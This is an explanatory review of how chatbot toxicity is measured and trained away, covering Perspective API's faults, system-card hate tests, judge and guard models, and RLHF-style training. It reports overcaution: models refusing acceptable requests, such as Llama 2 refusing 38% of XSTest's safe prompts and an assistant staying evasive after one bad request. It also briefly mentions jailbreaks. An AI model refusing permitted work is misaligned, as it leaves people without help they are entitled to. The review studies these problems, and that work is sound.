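Another difficulty is Perspective's definition of toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues object to this definition partly because, in one experiment, removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. They also found that Jigsaw's instructions to its raters did not match the definition, because raters could label a comment toxic if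 it met either condition.

The definition fits language models even less well. When a model completes half a sentence from a news article, there is no discussion for people to leave. In practice, researchers have treated the score as a general measure of offensiveness, and some have used it to detect hate speech or political incivility. It detects political incivility poorly. On tweets from members of the US Congress, no threshold gave Perspective an F1 score above 0.33 when compared with human judgements. F1 combines the share of uncivil tweets that a classifier finds with the share of the tweets it flags that are uncivil, and a perfect score is 1.

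### Missing context

Perspective scores each text without information about the speaker, the target or what came before. It therefore tends to flag text in which people use a slur about themselves or quote hateful language to condemn it, and to miss hatred that a reader needs background knowledge to recognise.

RealToxicityPrompts removes even more context, because Perspective scores only the model's continuation, without the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "The manager lost his job after telling a colleague that" and the model adds "she was a fat idiot". The complete sentence reports an insult and its consequences, but Perspective would presumably give the last five words a high score. It could also give too low a score if the prompt contains a slur and the model completes the hateful sentence in polite words.

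According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation doesn't mention. The limit doesn't affect continuations of 20 tokens, but in Jain and colleagues' multilingual test, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 524 characters on average, so Perspective may not have scored the ends of many of its continuations.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) acknowledges that toxicity is better judged with more context and with clarity about who is judging, and that its own evaluation lacks both. HELM's developers chose Perspective over newer classifiers because other researchers had already studied its weaknesses. This was a reasonable choice for a benchmark of many models, but the results still contain Perspective's errors.

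### Whether the score is a probability

Gehman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Perspective's score could be read as a probability of toxicity, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Calibration means adjusting a classifier's scores so that, for example, 70% of the texts that score 0.7 are toxic. Perspective's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, described the score similarly. A score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" was supposed to mean that eight in ten people would find the comment toxic.

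Researchers still repeat both versions. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) cites the 2020 argument about calibration, and *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes a score of 0.7 to mean that seven people in ten would object.

Hartmann and colleagues reject both readings. According to its technical documentation, Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. The probabilities would be right only for a collection with the same balance, and ordinary collections of text contain far less toxic material.

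The effect is large. Suppose that 7% of toxic texts and 3% of clean texts score about 0.7. In a collection that is half toxic, 70% of the texts with this score are toxic, so the score matches the probability that a text is toxic. But if only 200 of a model's 10,000 continuations are toxic, the same rates give 14 toxic texts and 294 clean ones with this score. Only about 4.5% of the texts that score 0.7 are then toxic.

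The same calculation gives about 16% for a score of 0.9 and 2% for a score of exactly 0.5, the threshold above which the test counts a continuation as toxic. It assumes that Perspective scores toxic and clean texts from a model as it scored those in Jigsaw's dataset, which is doubtful, so the percentages are only illustrative.

A score of 0.9 rather than 0.6 means that Perspective's classifier is more confident that a text is toxic, not that the toxicity is more severe. A crude but mild insult can be easier to classify than a cruel remark in polite language. The "maximum" in expected maximum toxicity is therefore the continuation that Perspective rates most likely to be toxic, which may not be the most hurtful one.

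Scores can still be useful for comparing two models if a researcher scores both at the same time and the models write similar kinds of text. The threshold matters more for measuring how often a model is toxic. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5, and many others use 0.7. According to Hartmann and colleagues, many studies don't report which threshold they used.

### Silent retraining

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, partly to correct its biases. Users could not keep using an older version, and Jigsaw said it could not announce every update. To measure the effect of these changes, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts texts in February 2023. They report that the number of prompts rated toxic had fallen by 49%, although the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46%.

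Some changes were clearly improvements. "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" scored 0.87 in 2020, which put it among the toxic prompts, and 0.01 by 2023. Several prompts that mentioned "IoT", short for the internet of things, also stopped counting as toxic. Only 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic. The prompts whose scores rose most contained obscenities that the older version had missed, often because of unusual spelling. Jigsaw had made Perspective more accurate, but the new scores were not comparable with the old ones.

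HELM's maintainers scored each model when they added it, so its ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Because the maintainers had published every continuation, Pozzobon and colleagues could rescore them all in April 2023, when HELM had been running for about six months. The toxic fraction changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic.

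That jump came from a small change in the toxic fraction, from 0.107 to 0.090. Many models were so close together that a slight difference in scoring could move one past a dozen others. The least toxic models stayed near the top. HELM's ranking could therefore separate clearly better models from clearly worse ones, but the order in the middle meant little.

Retraining Perspective can also make a new detoxification method look better than it is. Researchers often copy the results of earlier methods from published papers and score only their own method's output. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published output of one method, UDDIA, a few months after its paper appeared. Its expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%, although the text hadn't changed. A rival method scored with the newer version could have appeared to beat UDDIA by almost ten points without being any better.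 They advise always rescoring older outputs, and treating earlier results as out of date if the outputs aren't available. After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore outputs with it.

### Identity terms, dialect and language

Perspective's best-known fault is that it scores harmless sentences as toxic because they mention a minority. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains how this can happen even when the training labels are accurate. Most comments in the training data that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, because people with these identities receive so much abuse online, so the classifier learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity. Vasserman told Tech Brew that Jigsaw had added harmless comments containing such words to the training data. This evidently helped, as many of the prompts that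 stopped counting as toxic between 2020 and 2023 contained "black" or "white".

In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) looked for similar faults outside the West. They collected 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico, and found words that were unusually common in the tweets Perspective scored as toxic. They then replaced "person" with each word in 33 sentences such as "I am going to the movies with a person" and measured the change in score. Words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised the score of otherwise mild sentences. "You are a Tamilian!" (someone from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu) scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17.

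Ghosh and colleagues also found that Perspective underrated some offensive words. A very common Hindi obscenity followed by "let it go!" scored 0.10, while the same sentence with the English equivalent scored 0.97. They asked 25 people in each country to rate words for offensiveness, and the ratings largely confirmed that Perspective had made errors, although raters in Nigeria found some of the supposedly harmless words offensive.

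Perspective also disproportionately flags African American English, as do classifiers built by academics. It seems to do the same to German as a whole. In *Toxic Bias* (2023), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues scored German tweets about Covid vaccines and their English translations. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. On average, a moderator relying on Perspective would have removed four times as many tweets in German as in English.

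Translation can soften language, but probably not enough to explain this gap, since the scores of Italian tweets hardly changed when Nogara and colleagues translated them. More than a tenth of tweets from German-speaking countries also received one of ten exact scores, which suggests a defect in the classifier. Nogara and colleagues couldn't find the cause because they had no access to the system. A possible clue is that, according to Jain and colleagues, Perspective used a separate kind of model for German and Portuguese.

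Such errors mean that a model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts can rise when it writes about gay people and fall when it swears in Hindi. The errors may roughly cancel out when researchers compare two English-language models on the same prompts. This is less likely if one model has learned to avoid certain subjects, which can happen when its developer filters the training data with Perspective.

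### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Hartmann and colleagues describe a circular process in which a developer scores the training text with Perspective, deletes what it flags, trains a model on the rest, and then uses Perspective again to score the model's output. Any error in the filter is also an error in the test, so the test can't reveal it.

Perspective too often flags harmless writing in African American English as toxic, and the filter removes that writing from the training data. The resulting model rarely writes in this dialect and may understand it poorly, yet Perspective scores the model as less toxic because it avoids the dialect. Perspective also misses the Hindi obscenity, so the filter leaves it in, the model may learn to use it, and the test scores the result as harmless. In both cases the developer sees a low toxicity score and has no reason to investigate.

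Perspective's scores also determined which sentences went into RealToxicityPrompts and which of the prompts counted as toxic. Researchers used its scores as labels for training detoxification methods, which they then evaluated with Perspective. A method that learned to reproduce Perspective's mistakes would do well on such a test.

Vasserman warned that developers could easily filter out too much, and that a model might then be unable to talk about some identities or might treat "gay" or "Muslim" as a toxic word. In the same interview she recommended Perspective for both filtering and testing.

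The objection is logically sound, but nobody has shown how much difference the circularity makes. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge in their position paper that this part of their argument rests on qualitative evidence and their survey of the literature. Using a different scorer for the final test would help only if it had different faults, which is unlikely if it was trained on Jigsaw's data. Human ratings are a more independent check, but they are slow and expensive.

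### The closure and the alternatives

According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw is closing Perspective because advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool that only scores comments, and because it wants to work on other problems. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and isn't offering users direct help with moving to another service.

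To preserve what they could of Perspective's scores, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through it between May and August 2026 and saved the results for 5,897,618 texts. Most of the texts that Perspective failed to score were in languages it doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The archive contains the scores and an identifier for each text, but researchers have to get the texts themselves from the original datasets.

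The archive will let researchers score the same texts with a new classifier and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. It can't replace the service, because RealToxicityPrompts requires scores for a new model's continuations, which don't exist yet. Hartmann and colleagues also want the archive used only for historical comparison, since its scores contain all of Perspective's errors. They have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave to raters, which would let others run the old test and investigate faults such as the one in German.

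Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Anyone can download it and keep using the same version, so its scores are repeatable and silent retraining isn't a problem. But it was trained on data from three public competitions organised by Jigsaw, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author" and may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Researchers who replace Perspective with Detoxify may therefore still get some of the same errors.

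Companies also offer closed services. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories, but its standard name always refers to the latest model, so OpenAI can change the scorer without users noticing. As with Perspective, researchers who depend on it could face silent changes and eventually closure. Language models that judge text by a written policy are more flexible, but their results depend on the policy's wording.

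Hartmann and colleagues recommend that, until something better exists, researchers use human labels where possible, or open classifiers whose version they record. *Whispering Experts* had already replaced Perspective with its own classifier in 2024 because Jigsaw could change the service without notice. Such replacements make studies easier to repeat but harder to compare with older ones.

Hartmann and colleagues qualify their criticism by noting that outsiders could find so many faults in Perspective partly because Jigsaw disclosed so much about it. Jigsaw published training data, descriptions of its models and tests of their biases, including the failure on "I am a gay man", and then ran a public competition to reduce that kind of bias. Perspective also did better than academic classifiers at detecting hate speech in real-world tests, although all of them did badly. No comparable record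 exists for its closed competitors, so Perspective's long list of known faults is not evidence that those competitors are better.

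## How current chatbots are tested for hate and harassment

People mostly send chatbots requests, so the unfinished sentences in RealToxicityPrompts poorly represent ordinary use. Developers now test for hate by giving the model a request, or a whole conversation, and grading its reply against a written policy. They publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests.

### From continuations to replies

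RealToxicityPrompts uses a scorer to estimate how offensive up to 20 tokens of output look, without the prompt. System card tests normally give the grader both the request and the reply, and the grader decides whether the reply breaks a rule.

A grader that applies a written policy will reach a different verdict from a toxicity classifier in many cases. If a user asks for an essay arguing that Roma people are born criminals and the model writes it in calm academic prose, the essay breaks any sensible rule on hate, but a classifier might give it a low toxicity score. If another user asks what a slur means and where it came from, a good reply may have to repeat the slur. A classifier would probably flag that reply, but a grader applying the policy should let it pass.

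Tests built from hateful requests have a gap of their own, because they reveal little about abuse that nobody asked for.

### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the model's August update, gives separate figures for hate. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models had not handled well, and the conversations represent difficult examples from real use of its products. The score is the share of replies that do not break the relevant policy. OpenAI tests the model without the filters that protect the finished product, and at the lowest reasoning setting, which covers most everyday use.

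| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| Hate, requests with images | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |

OpenAI tests ChatGPT with deliberately hard prompts, which it introduced because models were getting nearly perfect scores on the older ones. It warns that the error rates don't represent average use, so a score of 0.982 does not mean that 1.8% of ChatGPT's replies are hateful.

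The differences between the hate scores are also too small to mean much. Three earlier models in the same comparison scored 1.000, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor. The scores 1.000, 0.982 and 0.965 are exactly what a test of 57 conversations would produce with zero, one and two failures. If the test is that small, a model that fails 5% of such conversations would still get a perfect score about one time in 20.

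The August card has no separate row for harassment, although OpenAI listed it as a category in its earlier card for GPT-5.2, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). So readers can't tell how often the newer models help someone write taunts aimed at a classmate, unless the taunts also count as hate.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) keeps the method but renames the score "safe completion rate" and also applies it to the actions a model takes. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across the safety tests. Its score for hate in requests with images was slightly lower, but that difference was not statistically significant either. OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different cards because its policies, prompts and graders change over time, so only models in the same table can be compared safely.

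### What Anthropic and Google report

Anthropic's main figure is the harmless response rate, the share of policy-violating requests that the model answers harmlessly. Anthropic reported a rate of 98.76% (±0.29 percentage points) for Claude Opus 4.1 in English-only tests. The rate combines requests from many policy areas, so it does not measure how the model handles hate specifically. A model could improve on weapons and get worse on racism while its overall rate stayed the same.

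Not all newer models have improved on this measure. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a score of 97.84% for the model, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations, Mythos 5.1 did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5.

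Anthropic tests its models with and without the system prompt used on its website, claude.ai. The safety instructions in that prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, and Anthropic reports the same for Claude Opus 5. A company that builds its own product on Claude may therefore get somewhat less cautious behaviour than visitors to claude.ai, unless it writes similar instructions.

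Google has published less that outsiders can interpret. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave automated safety test results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers could see whether the new model broke the rules more or less often than the old one, but not how often either did, and the card had no separate result for hate.

### Why refusals need a test of their own

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests, but it would also refuse a history teacher who wants a Nazi poster explained or a moderator who needs a slur translated. Developers therefore also test the model on acceptable requests that resemble harmful ones and count how often it refuses them. OpenAI has described a standard, automatically graded test set that covers both disallowed content and over-refusal.

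XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, is a public test of this kind. It has 250 acceptable prompts and 200 harmful ones that look similar. Many of the acceptable prompts use an alarming word in a harmless sense, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. Others ask about discrimination against imaginary groups, or absurd forms of discrimination against real ones. A model that reacts only to the wording will either refuse both kinds of prompt or answer both. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, refused 38% of the acceptable prompts outright.

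Over-refusal is now much rarer in the developers' own tests. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.78% of harmful requests. At these rates, a model that received 10,000 harmful requests and 100,000 acceptable ones, similar to those in the tests, would give about 22 harmful replies and refuse about 230 acceptable requests.

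The rates of hateful output and needless refusal don't show which error is worse. Developers may differ on whether one hateful pamphlet does more damage than ten needless refusals. OpenAI avoids choosing a weight by plotting the two rates against each other. It describes GPT-6 Astra as a Pareto improvement on GPT-5.6, meaning that Astra was better on at least one rate and no worse on the other. According to OpenAI, Astra is also less likely to attach excessive or judgmental warnings to its answers, which a test that counted only outright refusals would miss.

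Anthropic's results also show the trade-off in Mythos 5.1, which gave more undesirable replies to harmful requests but rarely refused acceptable ones. Opus 5 did well on both measures, with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. This shows that a developer can avoid needless refusals without accepting more harmful replies.

Like harmless response rates, over-refusal rates need careful interpretation when they combine several subjects. Most of the questions Opus 4.5 refused were about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so its 0.23% over-refusal rate is little evidence of how it treats a novelist writing a racist character.

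What counts as a correct reply has also changed. Developers used to train models either to help fully or to refuse, but OpenAI found that this worked badly when the user's intention was unclear from the prompt. OpenAI now aims for "safe completions", in which the model gives as much help as the policy allows. For example, a user who asks for a speech blaming immigrants for crime might get one that supports stricter border controls but makes no claim about immigrants' character. A grader that only checked for refusals would mark this reply as a failure, so graders have to judge the reply's content.

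### Judge models and guard models

Developers mostly use judge models, which are language models that grade another model's output, because few could afford to have people read every reply in these tests. The judge receives the conversation and written criteria and returns a verdict, sometimes with reasons. OpenAI calls its versions policy graders.

Developers fine-tune guard models to classify text, and can use them both to grade tests and to filter a live product. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, takes as input a list of forbidden categories with a description of each, followed by the conversation. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories violated. It can check the user's message or the assistant's reply.

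Google's ShieldGemma, from 2024, covers hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. The input ends by asking whether the text violates the stated policy, and the score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the next token:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. A cautious developer might block everything that scores above 0.3, while a more permissive one might block only what scores above 0.8.

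Developers can change a guard model's definition of toxicity, within limits, by editing its written policy, whereas Perspective's definition was fixed by its training. For example, "Men are trash" violates a policy that protects people on grounds of gender, but not one that covers only race and religion. OpenAI recommends its open guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, specifically for classifying content against a policy the developer supplies. As with Detoxify, anyone can download these models and keep using the same version.

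Graders can make mistakes even when they have a written policy. One version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. OpenAI found that some of the failures were grader errors. In a test with 57 conversations, one wrong verdict moves the score by almost two percentage points, as much as the difference between Sol and Luna on hate.

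### How much the grader matters

*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) scored the same texts with two graders. One was a judge model prompted to answer yes or no to whether a text was toxic. The other was a classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and trained on comments collected by Jigsaw. The table gives the share of texts that each grader labelled toxic, for two small open models before any detoxification. The last test in the table, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, consists of prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies.

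| Model and test | Judge model | RoBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, main toxicity test | 0.344 | 0.233 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.107 | 0.033 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity | 0.219 | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, main toxicity test | 0.268 | 0.219 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.123 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity | 0.224 | 0.232 |

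The judge was usually stricter than the classifier, but the gap varied so much that no fixed correction could convert one grader's figures into the other's. On the main test, the judge labelled about one and a half times as many of Gemma's texts toxic as the classifier did, and on RealToxicityPrompts more than three times as many. In the last row, the classifier was slightly stricter.

The choice of grader also affects conclusions about detoxification. Dixon and colleagues compared methods of steering, and on the main test one of the older methods reduced Llama's toxicity from 0.219 to 0.100 when scored by the classifier, but only from 0.268 to 0.257 when scored by the judge. On Gemma, which method scored best depended on the grader.

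The judge may well be closer to human opinion, since it can recognise insults that contain no rude words. But it may also be too strict, and checking this would require human labels for the same texts. When a study reports results from only one grader, readers can't tell how much those results depend on the choice of grader.

### Tests by outsiders

Each developer chooses different prompts, policies and graders for the tests in its system cards. A score of 0.98 from OpenAI is therefore hardly comparable to a rate of 98% from Anthropic. Ranking the models requires asking them all the same questions.

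The Anti-Defamation League tested six models for antisemitism and extremism in its *AI Index*, published in January 2026. Its researchers held more than 25,000 chats with the models between August and October 2025. They asked the models whether they agreed with hateful statements, asked them open-ended questions, and uploaded documents and images and asked for talking points supporting the content. A model scored well if it recognised the prejudice and argued against it. Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100, and Grok scored lowest, with 21, even though xAI had by then replaced the version of Grok that praised Hitler.

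A gap of 59 points is too large to be explained by small grading errors, but what the scores mean is more debatable. One of the League's three categories was anti-Zionist statements, and many people regard at least some of these as political opinion rather than hatred. The scoring also favours models that argue back, so a model that neutrally summarised an extremist leaflet for a researcher could lose points for doing what OpenAI's rules allow. All six models are also now more than a year old.

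AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including hate. It keeps 12,000 of its prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. Guard models check the replies for violations, and each system gets one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent", based mostly on how its violation rate compares with that of a reference built from open models. The grades are easy to read, but what counts as good depends largely on the reference rather than on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. Each test is a single request and reply, so AILuminate can't detect a model that gives way to persuasion over a longer conversation. It also doesn't penalise over-refusal, so a model that declined every request would get the top grade.

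*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) describes safety as a "contextual and plural concept" that is hard to standardise. This is true for hate, because a school and a publisher of crime novels need different limits. Evaluators therefore have good reason to publish results by category, along with the policy the grader applied, so that each organisation can find the figures relevant to it.

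### Toxicity's place among the safety tests

Hate now takes up a very small part of a system card. In OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the chapter on model safety runs from page 7 to page 12 and covers hate along with self-harm, violence, the protection of minors and other subjects. The chapter on alignment, which deals with models that ignore restrictions or deceive their users, is more than 20 pages long, and the chapter on monitorability, or how well people can follow a model's reasoning, is nearly 30. One of the card's jailbreak tests uses a fixed set of attacks that cover biology, violence and cybersecurity but not hate.

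The order of chapters in system cards has also changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself before its chapter on model safety. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 had its harmlessness tests in the main text, starting on page 37, while the card for Claude Mythos Preview had them in an appendix starting on page 218.

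Page counts are a crude measure of priority, since a test that models nearly always pass needs only one line in a table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, skips the parts of the card that look as expected, and many readers probably do the same. OpenAI's scores for hate are among its highest in any category, so its staff have less to gain from more work on hate than on gore or extremism. The worst outcomes also differ greatly in scale, since a chatbot that helps someone build a biological weapon could cause a great many deaths.

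Low toxicity has thus become a minimum standard that developers check at every release, while they focus most new testing elsewhere. That is reasonable as long as the checks resemble real use. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on an earlier card, Mowshowitz cares little whether a determined user can get a model to make hateful statements if this rarely happens in practice. He welcomes OpenAI's decision to report results on real traffic as well as on hard prompts. His view seems right for private chats, but less so for a bot like Grok that replies in public.

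## How chat models are trained to avoid toxic answers

Today's chatbots do well on tests for hateful output mainly because of the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 and described in 2022, several months before it released ChatGPT.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages of training. To illustrate what each stage does, suppose a user makes a hostile request: "Write a message telling my flatmate he's a filthy pig for never washing up."

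The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after testing how well they recognised sensitive text and responded to sensitive requests. The examples covered about 13,000 prompts. For the flatmate request, a contractor might write: "The dishes have been in the sink all week. Please wash them tonight." Training then makes each word of that answer more likely after that request, using the same next-token loss as pre-training.

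In the second stage, the model writes between four and nine answers to one prompt, and a contractor ranks them. The answers might be a firm message without insults, a string of abuse, a lecture on kindness and an irrelevant paragraph about dishwashers. Ranking four answers gives six pairs in which one answer beats the other, and ranking nine gives 36. OpenAI used pairs from about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number for how good an answer is. The loss for one pair is

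loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the contractor preferred, y⁻ is the other answer, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the contractor preferred the firm message, and it scores 1.5 while the abuse scores 0.5, the difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. Training reduces the loss, so it moves the scores towards the contractor's order.

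The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores instead of examples. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody has to read the answers at this stage. Training tries to increase

total = r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

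where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that it gave after the first stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from that starting point. OpenAI used a β of 0.02. If the firm message scores 1.5 but has become e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.2 and the total is 1.3.

OpenAI needed the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to what the contractors ranked. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. OpenAI also mixed pre-training text into this stage, because reinforcement learning alone had made the language model worse at tasks such as translation and reading comprehension.

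This procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Training the largest InstructGPT model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 to pre-train GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.

Whether a model learns to be polite depends on which answers the contractors rank highest, because nothing in the mathematics favours politeness. During training, OpenAI asked contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so a contractor could reasonably have ranked an abusive answer first if the user had asked for one. For the final evaluation, OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues explain that training a model to be harmless against a user's wishes involved difficult design decisions, which they left for later.

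### What happened to toxicity

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, generating one continuation for each. They chose openings evenly across the toxicity scale, so the scores are higher than a random sample would give. They also varied the instruction placed before each opening. The table shows Perspective toxicity scores for the largest models. The middle column is for a model that had learned only from demonstrations.

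| Instruction | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when instructed to be respectful, in which case it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. With no instruction, the two were practically equal. When asked for offensive text, InstructGPT had a toxicity score 40% higher than GPT-3's. For the middle-sized models, with six billion weights, the scores in this last case were 0.512 for InstructGPT and 0.261 for GPT-3. Human ratings for 1,729 of the prompts confirmed the results for respectful instructions and for no instruction.

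OpenAI had mostly trained the model to follow instructions. This was useful progress, because a developer could now lower toxicity with a sentence in the prompt, but it also made the model better at producing abuse for anyone who asked for it.

The model trained only on demonstrations looks better in the table, and human raters also found it the least toxic. However, the raters liked its continuations least and thought they followed least well from the openings. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model often wrote very short or degenerate text.

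### AI feedback and written principles

Human rankings are expensive, and people apply their own standards when the instructions are vague. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. In an earlier project at Anthropic, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The resulting assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

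Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human judgements of harm with a model's own judgements, guided by a list of about ten short principles. They began with an assistant that they had trained only to be helpful, and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. The flatmate request would probably have produced a stream of insults. The training then had two phases:

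1. The researchers ask the model to list the ways in which its answer is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and then to rewrite it without them. They repeat this several times, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tune a pre-trained model on the final versions.
2. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace the contractors' rankings of harm. The researchers combine them with human rankings of helpfulness, train a reward model on the mixture, and use it for reinforcement learning as OpenAI did.

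Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels of harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers had instructions to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and Bai and colleagues had designed the method to produce a model that explains its objections. The experiment still shows that a developer can train a fairly harmless assistant without people labelling any answers as harmful.

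The principles are also much easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private rankings. But Bai and colleagues admit that they chose theirs in a "fairly ad hoc" way and that automating the judgements could make decisions harder to see.

### Rules inside the reward

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves much open to interpretation by the model that applies it. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI wanted more control. Their policy, described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), covered hate speech, erotic content, criminal advice and self-harm. It specified which requests a chat model should refuse, which it should answer, and what a good refusal looks like.

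Mu and colleagues broke the policy into simple statements that are either true or false of an answer, for example that it contains an apology or criticises the user's values. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward is then

total = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where r(x, y) is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Most of the φs are the grader's probabilities, and the rest combine several of these to estimate, for instance, how likely the answer is to be ideal. The ws are weights, which the researchers fit so that better answers under the policy get higher totals. If the grader is 90% sure that a refusal is judgmental, and that statement has a weight of −0.5, the refusal loses 0.45 points. To change the policy, OpenAI can edit the statements and refit the weights, which takes minutes on a laptop, before training the model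 again.

In a blind evaluation by members of the team, a model trained on human safety rankings gave no unsafe answers but refused 15% of acceptable requests. A model trained with rule-based rewards gave unsafe answers 2.7% of the time and refused 3% of acceptable requests. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the rule-based grader rated 0.2% of answers unsafe for the model trained on human rankings, 4% for the one trained with rules and 31% for one with no safety training.

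The human data had also failed at first, when the model from the initial run refused every acceptable request in the test set. Mu and colleagues traced this to a shortage of examples in which contractors had ranked a needless refusal low. Without enough such examples, a reward model can't learn that refusing is sometimes wrong.

One weakness of rules is that the grader can make mistakes. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, but the smallest did so only 44% of the time. Rules are also better suited to behaviour that a developer can describe exactly. It is easy to check whether a refusal contains an apology, but harder to check whether a joke about a nationality is affectionate or contemptuous.

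### Training a model to reason about a policy

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives developers another way to teach a policy. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the central step, in which the developer gives a capable reasoning model a prompt and the relevant policy, has it write out its reasoning and an answer, and then fine-tunes a model to produce both from the prompt alone. OpenAI's original work used the same model in both roles, while others have used a strong model to teach a weaker one.

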